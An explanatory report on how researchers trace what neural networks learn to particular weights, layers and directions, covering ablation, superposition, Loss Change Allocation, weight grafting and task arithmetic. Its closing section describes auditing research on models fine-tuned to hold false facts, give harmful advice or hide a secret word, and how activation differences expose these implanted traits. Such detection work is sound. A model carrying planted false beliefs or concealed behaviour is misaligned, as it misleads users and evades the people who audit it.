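# Tracing what large neural networks learn to their parts: modularity and credit assignment

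## What does it mean to trace a change in behaviour to a part of a network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT, have billions of weights, and a single training step may change most of them. When a model picks up a skill or a bad habit, it is therefore hard to tell where in the model the change took place. This is a form of the credit assignment problem: deciding how much each part of a learning system contributed to an outcome, and so how that part should change. Traceability is how far one can tie a behaviour, or a change in it, to identified parts of the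 network.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the problem in 1961 using the example of a chess program. The program receives the result at the end of a game, after making a vast number of internal decisions, and the result does not show which of them to reinforce. If the game involved a million decisions, each could be given a millionth of the credit, but Minsky thought that this works only where the reinforced connections are largely independent of one another, and that machines built that way solve problems poorly. Arthur Samuel's checkers program made the problem easier by producing a signal at every move, based on comparing its quick estimate of a position with the estimate it reached by looking several moves ahead. This signal helps to identify which move mattered, but not which part of the program should change.

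Minsky's cautionary case was a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them on a simple task such as combining two bits, and after each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. It solved some very simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed the failure to rewarding instructions one by one, when a working program owes its success to groups of instructions that do a job together. Neural networks raise much the same question of what to credit, since an observer can learn about as little from a single weight as from a single instruction.

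### How backpropagation spreads a correction

Backpropagation computes a separate correction for every weight. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that it can train networks with hidden units, which lie between input and output and whose proper activity the task does not specify. Developers now train state-of-the-art networks almost exclusively this way, according to *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023), a survey of the alternatives. Working out the corrections is hard, Ororbia explains, because the effect of an early unit depends on all the connections and activities that come after it.

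Two weights are enough to show the method. An input *x* passes through weight *w*₁ to a hidden unit, *h* = *w*₁*x*, and from there through weight *w*₂ to the output, *y* = *w*₂*h*. Let *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 3, so that the output is 6, and let the desired output *d* be 5. The error is *E* = ½(*y* − *d*)² = 0.5. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards:

- At the output, the error changes at the rate *y* − *d* = 1.
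- For *w*₂, multiply by the activity of the hidden unit: 1 × 2 = 2.
- For *w*₁, carry the signal back through *w*₂, which gives 1 × 3 = 3, and multiply by the input: 3 × 1 = 3.

These rates are the gradients. Training then subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, *w*₁ falls to 1.97 and *w*₂ to 2.98, and the output drops from 6 to about 5.87.

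The procedure changed both weights after one example, but it did not establish which was wrong. It could not have, because either lowering *w*₁ alone to 1.67 or lowering *w*₂ alone to 2.5 would have removed the error. The correction to *w*₁ was larger only because *w*₂ was large. Rumelhart and colleagues derived the general rule that the gradient of a weight is the error signal at the receiving unit multiplied by the activity of the sending unit. The gradient is zero only if the sending unit was inactive or no error signal reached the receiving unit, so every example normally updates every weight that took part in the computation.

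Practical details of training also make a log of which weights moved at a given step an imperfect guide to what the network learned from that step's examples. Rumelhart and colleagues added up the gradients of all their examples before each change, and present-day training works on batches, so a single step combines the effects of many examples. They also used momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, so a weight can move even when the current examples give it no gradient. In one experiment they shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change.

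### The parts of a transformer

Since single weights are too small to be informative, researchers look for larger parts. Most language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then adds to this list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, its final value is a plain sum:

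final value = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

An attention head copies information from one token's position to another's. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and add their results independently. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the list of numbers at that position, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result again. This report follows *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) in using "neuron" for a number in the expanded middle of the MLP, though the word can refer to any single number inside a network.

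Researchers can choose how finely to divide a network into parts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses individual attention heads and whole MLP layers as its components, but one could also split an MLP into neurons or treat all the heads in a layer as one component.

Credit is hard to divide even though every head and every MLP layer contributes its own term to the sum, because later parts compute on what earlier parts have added. A head in the third layer may matter mostly through what a head in the twentieth does with its output, but in the sum that effect appears in the later head's term. The individual numbers of the residual stream don't make good parts either. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The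 stream also has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model there are a hundred times as many neurons below as there are dimensions to carry their results.

### Updated, used, or causal

Someone who asks which part of a network is responsible for a behaviour may want to know which parts training updated, which parts the network uses when it produces the behaviour, or which parts cause the behaviour, meaning that changing them would change it.

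An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A small network decides on refund requests and grants a refund when the output of unit C exceeds 1. Unit A becomes active if the purchase is more than thirty days old, and lowers C. Unit B detects the language of the letter and affects only the language of the reply. On a typical late request, the letter adds 1.5 to C and A subtracts 1, which leaves 0.5, so the network refuses. The developers then fine-tune the network, training it further on a small set of new examples in which staff granted late refunds. They let only the weights leading into A change. Those weights shrink until A no longer becomes active, so C rises to 1.5 and the network grants late requests.

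| Unit | Did fine-tuning update it? | Is it active on a late request now? | Decision if one sets it to zero now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Still grants |
| B | No | Yes | Still grants |
| C | No | Yes | Refuses |

Training changed only unit A, which now does nothing. Unit C produces the grants, and its weights are the same as before. Restoring A's old weights would bring C back to 0.5 and end the late refunds, so the change in A caused the change in behaviour, even though C now produces that behaviour. Someone who wants to reverse the effect of training would be right to look at A, and someone who wants to know how the network now reaches its decisions would be right to look at C.

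The three questions also require different evidence. Comparing weights before and after training shows what changed. Recording activity shows which parts the network used. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many sub-networks, produce such a record as they run. Gradient routing is a training method that sets in advance which parts of the network chosen data can update. Only an intervention, such as setting a unit's output to zero, directly tests whether a part causes a behaviour.

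Tracing a behaviour to training examples is a separate task, called training-data attribution. One of its main tools, the influence function, estimates without retraining the model how its output would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight or left out. For the refund network, the result would be a list of letters in which staff granted late requests. That list would explain why the network changed, but would not show whether the change was in A, in C or spread across the network.

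### Ablation

The standard intervention is ablation, which means switching off a part of the network, for instance by setting its output to zero. The effect is the difference between the intact and the ablated network on some measure of performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, distinguishes between using such experiments to show that a set of parts is necessary for a behaviour and using them to show that it is sufficient. The set is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs on activity taken from a different, corrupted input.

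Neither result translates simply into a share of responsibility. In the two-weight network above, setting either weight to zero takes the output from 6 to 0, so each weight appears to be responsible for the whole output. But if two units are redundant, so that either can do a job alone, removing one has no effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. This is a practical worry because many behaviours of language models depend on several redundant pathways, which according to Barez and colleagues often makes strict necessity and sufficiency hard to achieve.

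Setting a unit to zero can also mislead. Suppose that a unit's output stays close to 5 whatever the input. It carries no information, but later layers have adjusted to the 5, so setting it to zero may still ruin the network's output. Researchers therefore often substitute the unit's average output, or its output on another input. They also need control tasks to check whether other capabilities suffer. Deleting a language model's embeddings would destroy its ability to use French, but also all its other abilities. Localisation, the claim that a capability depends mainly on one identified part, requires both a large loss in that capability and small losses elsewhere.

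### Modules by design and modules that emerge

A module is a set of units or parameters that one can treat as a single part, because using, changing or removing it has limited effect on the rest. Some modules are built into the architecture and others emerge in training. The 1986 paper on backpropagation has an early example of each. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relative. The designers wired the inputs for people to one group of six units and the inputs for relationships to another group of six, but the roles of the units within each group emerged in training. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six units for people mainly separated English from Italian, another encoded a person's generation,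 and a third the branch of the family. The inputs had a separate unit for each person and contained none of these distinctions explicitly. The network also correctly answered the four facts it had never seen.

The researchers inferred the roles from the pattern of weights and reported no test in which they removed a unit. That matters because a network can be modular in structure without being modular in function, and vice versa. It is modular in structure if its units fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It is modular in function if each group serves one kind of input or task much more than others. Two halves with no connection between them are completely separate in structure, but if both are trained on the same task and their outputs are averaged, they may do identical work. Conversely, the units that serve one task may be scattered across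 every layer. A map of the connections can suggest where to look for a specialised part, but confirming that it exists takes an ablation.

### Superposition

So far each unit has had one function, but many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is something in the input that the network represents, such as the colour blue or a French word. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units, so a single unit helps represent several features.

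Two units can hold three features in this way. With the first unit's activity on one axis and the second's on the other, the features can point in three evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer measures a feature by projecting the current activity onto that feature's direction. A feature that occurs alone at strength 1 reads as 1 on its own direction and −0.5 on the other two, and a threshold at zero discards the negative readings. The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together, since all three at equal strength would cancel out.

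Suppose we want to find the part responsible for the feature at (−0.5, 0.87). Setting the first unit to zero lowers the feature's reading to 0.75 and also wipes out the feature at (1, 0). Setting the second unit to zero lowers the reading to 0.25 and makes the feature indistinguishable from the one at (−0.5, −0.87). The feature is stored across both units, and removing either one also damages another feature. We could instead treat the direction itself as the part and remove only the activity along it. This deletes the feature, but it also lowers the reading of each of the other two, when it occurs alone, from 1 to 0.75. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the directions can be nearly perpendicular and the damage to any one feature much smaller, though there are many more features to damage. Training has the same problem, because an example that involves a single feature changes the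 weights of both units and so disturbs how the network stores the others.

No one has proven that large language models work like this. Barez and colleagues regard superposition as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons, though common, do not establish it. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. Under either explanation, ablating a polysemantic neuron can affect several features at once. Many researchers have therefore turned from neurons to directions, which they extract with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. This method has recovered millions of features from large models, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons. The survey warns, however, that many of these features may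 play no causal part in what the model does, so directions need the same tests by intervention as neurons.

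## How can an improvement during training be divided among the parameters?

Training reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error. Comparing the weights before and after training shows how far each one moved, but not how much it contributed to the reduction, because a weight can move far while hardly affecting the loss. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Loss Change Allocation, a method that divides the whole change in the loss among the parameters, which are the weights and the network's other adjustable numbers.

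### One term for each parameter and step

Let θ be the list of all parameters and *L*(θ) the loss over the entire training set. Training moves θ along a path from its starting point θ₀ to its end point θ_T. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the loss is the integral of the gradient along that path:

*L*(θ_T) − *L*(θ₀) = ∫ ∇*L*(θ) · dθ

The dot product is a sum with one product for each parameter: the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, times the distance the parameter moves. The integral therefore splits into one part per parameter, and since training proceeds in steps, each part splits again into one term per step. Over a short step the slope hardly changes, so the term for parameter *i* at step *t* is roughly

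*A*(*t*, *i*) ≈ (slope of *L* with respect to θᵢ at step *t*) × (change in θᵢ during step *t*)

Lan and colleagues say that a parameter helped if its term is negative, meaning that its movement lowered the loss, and that it hurt if the term is positive. The term is zero if the parameter stays still, however steep the slope, or if it moves where the loss is flat.

In the two-weight network of the previous section, the slopes were 3 for *w*₁ and 2 for *w*₂, and the step moved the weights by −0.03 and −0.02. Their terms are −0.09 and −0.04, which add up to −0.13. The error actually fell from 0.5 to 0.379, a change of −0.121.

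Both weights helped here because the same example supplied both the step and the gradients. If training subtracts from each weight a multiple of that weight's gradient, the gradient times the movement can never be positive. Lan and colleagues avoid this by taking the movement from an ordinary training step on a small batch and the gradient from the whole training set. A movement that lowers the loss on the batch can then count as harmful if it raises the loss over all the examples. An earlier measure of importance by Zenke, Poole and Ganguli used the batch's own gradients, and according to Lan and colleagues it overestimated each parameter's contribution.

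### Making the terms add up

The approximation for the two-weight network overstated the fall in the loss by about 7 per cent, because the slopes shrank as the weights moved. Such errors accumulate, since the loss tends to curve upwards along the direction of a step. When Lan and colleagues summed the first-order terms over whole training runs, the total overstated the fall by 75 per cent in the best case and by more than 4,000 per cent in the worst.

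They therefore measured the slope at the start, middle and end of each step and averaged the three values with weights 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. These are the weights of Simpson's rule, which here amounts to the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard numerical integration method. For the two-weight network, this average gives −0.0839 for *w*₁ and −0.0371 for *w*₂, and their sum, −0.1210, matches the true change to four decimal places. When a step's error was still above 0.001, the researchers divided the step into shorter pieces. The remaining error over whole runs was below 0.3 per cent.

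This takes a lot of computing time, because every step now needs gradients over the full training set. For an image network with 273,066 parameters, these calculations took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor. They would add more than a day over the 5,000 steps of the run, while the network otherwise trained in about two hours.

All the terms are in units of loss, so one can add them over the weights of a neuron or a layer, over a stretch of training, or over both. One can also replace the total loss with the loss on a single class of examples. Lan and colleagues found a neuron in the first layer of a digit-reading network that contributed mainly to recognising zeros. One can also divide the same fall in loss among training examples instead of parameters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning (2023)*, a textbook, describes the simplest case, in which each step uses one example and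 that example gets the credit for the resulting change in loss.

### Half the parameters hurt at any moment

Lan and colleagues applied the method to four image classifiers. Two read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and two sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They trained each network both with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure described earlier, with momentum added, and with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The table gives the average share of parameters that helped in a step, excluding those whose term was zero.

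| Network | Data | Parameters | Helped, SGD | Helped, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | MNIST | 84,060 | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 808,970 | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 273,066 | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 1,371,658 | 51.1% | 50.2% |

No minority of parameters reliably produced the improvement either. Most parameters helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the other half. One reason is that weights swing back and forth. In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, a weight reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average. Momentum carries a weight past the lowest point of its valley and up the other side, so it helps on the way down, hurts on the way up, and helps again when it returns. The net improvement is what remains after most of these contributions cancel, and unusually large contributions account for much more of it than they would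 if contributions followed a bell curve.

This makes a single step a poor unit for assigning responsibility, at least in networks like these. In one update, about as many parameters would make the network worse as would make it better, and a few steps later many of them would have the opposite effect.

### Whole layers that hurt

Some layers raise the loss overall, even when the contributions of all their parameters are summed over a whole training run, which might be expected to cancel out the noise. In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the first and last layers did so consistently over ten runs, while all the others lowered the loss. In both MNIST networks trained with SGD, every layer lowered the loss overall.

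Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late. While one layer's weights swing across a valley in the loss, the other weights also move and change the valley's shape. If a layer climbs a slope and the other layers flatten it before the layer comes back down, the descent lowers the loss by less than the climb raised it. To test this, they varied the last layer's momentum, which makes updates depend on old information. At the usual setting of 0.9, the information in an update is on average nine steps old. They kept the other layers at that setting. As they reduced the last layer's delay from nine steps to zero, its total moved almost linearly from hurting to helping a great deal, and the layers next to it began to hurt.

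Taking momentum from 0.9 to 0 changes the delay, but in the usual form of the rule it also makes a layer's steps about ten times shorter. Step length alone doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers cut the last layer's learning rate tenfold and left its momentum alone, its total was close to that of a layer that never moves, and it did not start to help strongly. So timing does appear to matter in this network. The experiment doesn't explain why the last layer lags in ordinary training, where all layers have the same momentum.

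The researchers also froze layers at their random starting values, with results that bear on how to read the numbers:

- Freezing the last layer of ResNet-20 improved the loss on both training and test data.
- Freezing the first layer, which had also hurt, brought no improvement, because the neighbouring layers then helped less.
- In AllCNN with SGD the last layer hurt as well, but freezing it made the final loss worse.

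The loss depends on all the layers together, so freezing one layer changes the contributions of the others. A positive total for a layer therefore does not mean that the network would have done better if that layer had been frozen.

### The same gain, divided in different ways

A product of two numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a score *B* = *ab* rises by 5, from 1 to 6, as (*a*, *b*) goes from (1, 1) to (3, 2). Changing *a* alone would have raised the score by 2, and changing *b* alone by 1. The other 2 points appear only when both change.

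Integrating along a path always accounts for the full 5 points, but the shares depend on the path. If *a* moves first, its credit is 2 because *b* is still 1, and the credit of *b* is then 3 because *a* is already 3. If *b* moves first, its credit is only 1, and the credit of *a* is then 4. If both move in a straight line, with *a* = 1 + 2*t* and *b* = 1 + *t* for *t* from 0 to 1, the credit of *a* is the integral of *b* × 2, which is 3, and the credit of *b* is the integral of *a* × 1, which is 2.

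| Path from (1, 1) to (3, 2) | Credit to *a* | Credit to *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* first, then *b* | 2 | 3 |
| *b* first, then *a* | 4 | 1 |
| Straight line | 3 | 2 |

All three divisions are complete and arithmetically correct. They differ only in how they assign the 2 points of interaction. Moving *a* first gives both points to *b*, moving *b* first gives both to *a*, and following the straight line gives one to each. The output of the two-weight network is a product of this kind, and real networks contain vast numbers of them because each layer multiplies the outputs of earlier layers.

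Loss Change Allocation follows the path that training actually took, treating each step as a straight line. This is a reasonable choice for a history of training, since it credits each parameter with the effect of its movement at the time, given the values of the other parameters. But the credit depends on the path as well as the end points. Two runs could begin and end with identical parameters, and so reduce the loss by the same total amount, yet divide that reduction differently among the parameters.

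### Averaging over orders

Economists have long faced the same problem when dividing a joint cost. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm whose spending on an imported good rises because the quantity, the price and the exchange rate have all changed. The firm may want to know how much of the rise to attribute to the department that negotiates the price. Spending rises by 86 in the example, but multiplying each change by its slope at the end point gives attributions that add up to 130.5, which is the same first-order error on a larger scale.

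The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, avoids favouring a particular order by averaging over all of them. To compute it, we switch the variables from their old values to their new ones, one at a time, and record the change each switch makes. We repeat this for every possible order and average the changes for each variable. In the example, *a* gets the average of 2 and 4, which is 3, and *b* gets the average of 3 and 1, which is 2.

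The straight path gives these same shares for simple products, but the two methods can disagree on other functions. Sun and Sundararajan proved that they agree in general only when the function is the sum of a multilinear part, in which no variable is raised to a power above one, and functions of single variables. For *a*²*b*, as both variables go from 0 to 1, the straight path gives *a* two-thirds of the credit and *b* one-third. Shapley averaging gives each a half, because the value changes only when the second variable switches, and each variable is second in half of the orders. The error of the two-weight network contains the term ½*w*₁²*w*₂², so the two methods can disagree there too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, characterise methods of this kind by how they distribute interactions among the variables, and conclude that researchers need to choose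 a method with a goal in mind.

Exact Shapley averaging is infeasible for a network with 84,060 parameters, since even ten parameters have more than 3.6 million possible orders. The method also evaluates networks that never existed during training, in which some parameters have their final values and others still have their initial ones. Such a mixture may work very badly, and its loss then affects the credit given to parameters whose changes worked well on the path training actually took.

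Formal requirements have not settled the choice either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks (2017)* used a straight-line integral, called integrated gradients, to divide a network's output among the features of its input, such as the pixels of an image. The paper argued that only path methods satisfy a set of basic requirements, including completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method (2022)* pointed out that averages over several paths satisfy them too. *IG-Lens (2026)* applies the integral inside a network, dividing the probability of a prediction among the layers of a transformer. It assigns credit for one prediction by a finished model, so it addresses which parts the network uses, whereas Loss Change Allocation concerns learning.

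### From image networks to transformers

The networks studied in 2019 were small even for their time, and none was a transformer. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a standard translation transformer, which has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. They trained it on two common benchmarks, one German to English and the other English to German. To save time, they computed the slopes on a new batch at each step instead of on all the data, which only doubled the training time. On a sample of 10,000 sentences, they compared the resulting ranking of the model's parts with the ranking from the full calculation. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.905, where 1 means identical order. This supports the ranking but not the size of each share,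 because the method used the first-order formula that had badly overstated the fall in loss in 2019.

Zhu and colleagues divided each group's total contribution by its number of parameters. By this measure, the higher layers of the decoder contributed more than the lower ones, and in the encoder the first and last layers contributed more than those in between. The word embeddings contributed very little per parameter, but their total could still be substantial, because an embedding table has a row for every word in the vocabulary and the rows for rare words seldom receive a useful update. The embeddings of frequent words contributed far more than those of rare words.

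Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions*, summed the weights' contributions instead of averaging them. They trained twelve-layer transformers to fill in masked words, to predict the next word, or to translate. In all three cases the MLP layers contributed much more than the attention heads, partly because each MLP matrix in these models had four times as many weights as an attention matrix. The pattern across layers depended on the task more than on the language or the amount of data. Sums are better for finding where learning took place, and averages for finding how much each weight contributed.

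Vázquez and colleagues never found a whole layer that was harmful over the course of training. They suggest that the task, the architecture or the size of the networks may explain the difference from the 2019 study. The optimiser may also matter, because they used Adam, and in the 2019 study AllCNN had a harmful layer with SGD but none with Adam. The method can therefore detect harmful layers in particular networks, but such layers are not a general feature of training.

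More recently, researchers have questioned whether single parameters are the right things to credit. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) divide the change in loss on each example among directions in the space of all parameters, where moving along one direction changes many weights at once. They choose directions along which the loss is sharply curved at some point in training. They then group examples whose loss falls at similar times along the same direction, assuming that these examples depend on the same newly learned skill.

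Their clearest test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They looked for the skill of carrying a 1 from one column to the next. When they grouped output digits by the ordinary loss, at most 51 per cent of the digits in any group involved a carry. The best group reached 79 per cent with Loss Change Allocation on single parameters and 97 per cent with their directions. The comparison somewhat favours directions, because the single-parameter version used only the 50 parameters with the largest final values. Random directions reached 90 per cent, so more than half of the gain over single parameters did not depend on choosing the directions carefully. Choosing them carefully mattered more for finding skills that appeared late, after the overall loss had levelled off.

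The researchers also trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This model is still tiny compared with current language models. The researchers say the main obstacles to using larger models are the amount of computation needed to calculate the directions and the need to save the model frequently. They also warn that a direction, like a neuron, may combine several concepts.

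### Credit for learning is not a description of what a part does

A parameter that does not change during training receives no credit, however much the network relies on it. When Lan and colleagues froze the last layer of ResNet-20, the layer's total credit was exactly zero, even though every prediction still passed through it. Similarly, Unit C in the previous section's refund network produces the late refunds, but its weights would receive no credit for them.

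High credit is also hard to interpret. It means that the loss was falling along a parameter's path while the parameter moved. It doesn't show whether the weight now helps to detect an edge, stores part of a fact or merely rescales the output of another layer. A weight may also get its credit early in training, for a rough solution that the network later replaces, and do little in the finished model. Because Lan and colleagues measured the loss on the training set, some of the credit may be for memorising examples. They propose comparing the shares on training and held-out data, which could show which layers overfit.

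The method also requires a record of the parameters throughout training, so it cannot be applied with only the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. Even with a full record, researchers need an intervention such as ablation to find out what a highly credited layer does in the trained network.

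## When fine-tuning changes a model, which parts carry the change?

Developers seldom record every step of fine-tuning, but they usually have the model from before and after. Researchers can therefore copy a part from one version into the other and check whether the new behaviour appears there. In the refund network of the first section, copying unit A's new weights into the old network would make it grant late refunds, while copying unit C's weights would change nothing because they are the same in both versions. Researchers have tried such transfers with weights, activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) and features extracted from the activations.

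### Copying a few weights into the old model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested how few of the changed weights a newly learned skill needs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, on 13 separate tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They then built a "grafted" model for each task, using a mask γ that marks every weight with a 1 or a 0:

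grafted weight = γ × (new value) + (1 − γ) × (old value)

The mask marks which weights get their fine-tuned values, and all the others keep their values from before fine-tuning. To choose the mask, the researchers started with the weights that fine-tuning had changed most, then adjusted the selection for 100 steps to reduce the error on the task. They did not train the weights any further.

Grafts of fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 per cent of the parameters, kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned performance on every task when the models were fine-tuned on the larger of two training sets. Average accuracy fell from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 per cent on sentence-pair tasks. The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy better than that of the fully fine-tuned models, which suggests that some of the discarded changes were overfitting.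 Choosing the weights that had moved farthest worked much worse at this size, so here, as with Loss Change Allocation, the distance a weight moved was a poor guide to its contribution.

This tests sufficiency, but the search for the mask might have found a new solution to the task instead of the one that fine-tuning found. The search used labelled examples of the task, and there are a great many ways to pick 8,500 weights out of tens of millions. The two models' answers are some evidence against this possibility. On one set of film reviews, each model was right about 92 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 86 per cent of the reviews, but they agreed on 95 per cent. Some of that extra agreement presumably comes from reviews that would mislead any model.

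The result also depended on the optimiser. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW instead, they found no small graft that performed well on the two tasks they tried. When they added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved, they again found small grafts that worked. So the same skill can be easy or hard to localise depending on how the model learned it.

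*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) later examined larger models trained with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for a model's outputs. Across seven algorithms and ten models, this training changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters and left the rest effectively unchanged. The changed weights overlapped between runs more than chance would predict, even when the runs used different data or algorithms. But they were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, so the finding does not point to a particular layer. This study measured which weights changed, while Panigrahi and colleagues measured how few were enough.

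### Grafting at one word at a time

An ordinary graft uses the same mixture of weights throughout a text. To find where a model retrieves a newly learned fact, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, let the mixture vary from token to token. The model could, for example, use its fine-tuned weights while reading an actor's name and its old weights everywhere else. Replacing activations is less precise, because it also overwrites what earlier layers added to the residual stream. Swapping weights keeps those earlier results and changes only the next computation.

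The researchers taught four models (versions of Llama 3, Gemma, GPT-2 and Pythia) 1,000 invented facts about which actors had appeared together in which films. The models then saw unfinished sentences that named one actor and had to fill in the other's name. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most probable next tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights at just two places, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. The model could either add the new information to the actor's representation when it read the name, or look it up just before answering. The second route was strong in Gemma and Llama and much weaker in the other two models.

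In Gemma and Llama, Nief and colleagues narrowed the second route further, using a model trained on the same kind of sentence but not the relevant facts. Grafting the MLP layers and the output matrices of the attention heads in the last quarter of the network, at the last token only, recovered most of the performance. The rest of the attention mechanism needed to have learned the task but not the particular fact. When they fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, the same two places again carried nearly all the learning, though each was weaker alone. All the tests used short, single-step questions and fairly small models.

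### Adding and subtracting the whole difference

Instead of looking for a small subset of the changed weights, one can treat the entire change as a portable object. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). A task vector is the list of differences between the fine-tuned and the original weights:

τ = θ_new − θ_old

Adding several task vectors to the original model produced a single model that did well on all the tasks. Subtracting one could remove a behaviour while leaving other abilities largely intact. For example, to make a model less toxic, one fine-tunes a copy on toxic text and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

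This success is surprising because changes to different weights interact. In the two-weight network, two task vectors that each raise a different weight by 1 would increase the output by 3 and 2 separately, but by 6 together.

Such interactions can help as well as harm. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations, in which the effects of weight changes add up exactly. Adding task vectors then gave significantly lower accuracy, so the original method must have benefited from the nonlinear part of the network, but subtraction worked better in the linear versions. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proved for a simplified kind of transformer task that addition works when tasks are unrelated or aligned, and subtraction when they are unrelated or contradictory. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*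 (2026), a survey, warns that addition relies on tasks using nearly perpendicular directions in weight space, and that interactions can produce behaviour no linear model would predict.

A task vector has an entry for every weight, so it gives little information about where in the network a change took place. Researchers can still use it to transfer the change to another model or to reverse it.

### Swapping activations between versions

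Comparing the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text shows how their processing differs. Comparing them number by number makes sense only because fine-tuning starts from the original model. Two models trained separately could do the same computation with differently rotated residual streams, but a fine-tuned model usually keeps roughly the same directions as the original.

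*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one version of a model into another and measures the effect on performance. The researchers used it to study entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to the things a text mentions. They had already identified a circuit for this task, a set of components that work together, in the original model. Three fine-tuned models used the same circuit in the same way, with some additional components. Patching showed that these models performed better because fine-tuning had improved the existing mechanism.

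A difference in activations doesn't necessarily arise where one observes it. In the refund network, unit C has an activity of 0.5 in the old version and 1.5 in the new one, but only because A has stopped lowering it. *TuCo* (2025) separates the two effects by giving the old and the new version of a layer the same input:

contribution of fine-tuning at a layer = (new layer's output) − (old layer's output)

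The result is zero for C, because both versions of C respond identically to the same input, and for A it is the change that fine-tuning made. The method adds up these contributions across the layers to estimate how much fine-tuning affected a single response.

### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Sometimes the difference in activations is regular enough to reveal what the model learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a single purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and six had been trained on harmful advice. Another six had learned to play a game in which they hid a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

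The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, halfway through the network. To interpret this difference, they used a tool called Patchscope to insert it into a prompt and recorded which words it made the model predict. They also steered each model by adding a multiple of its difference to its activations as it wrote. When steered this way, a model that had learned about cakes answered an unrelated request with text about cake baking.

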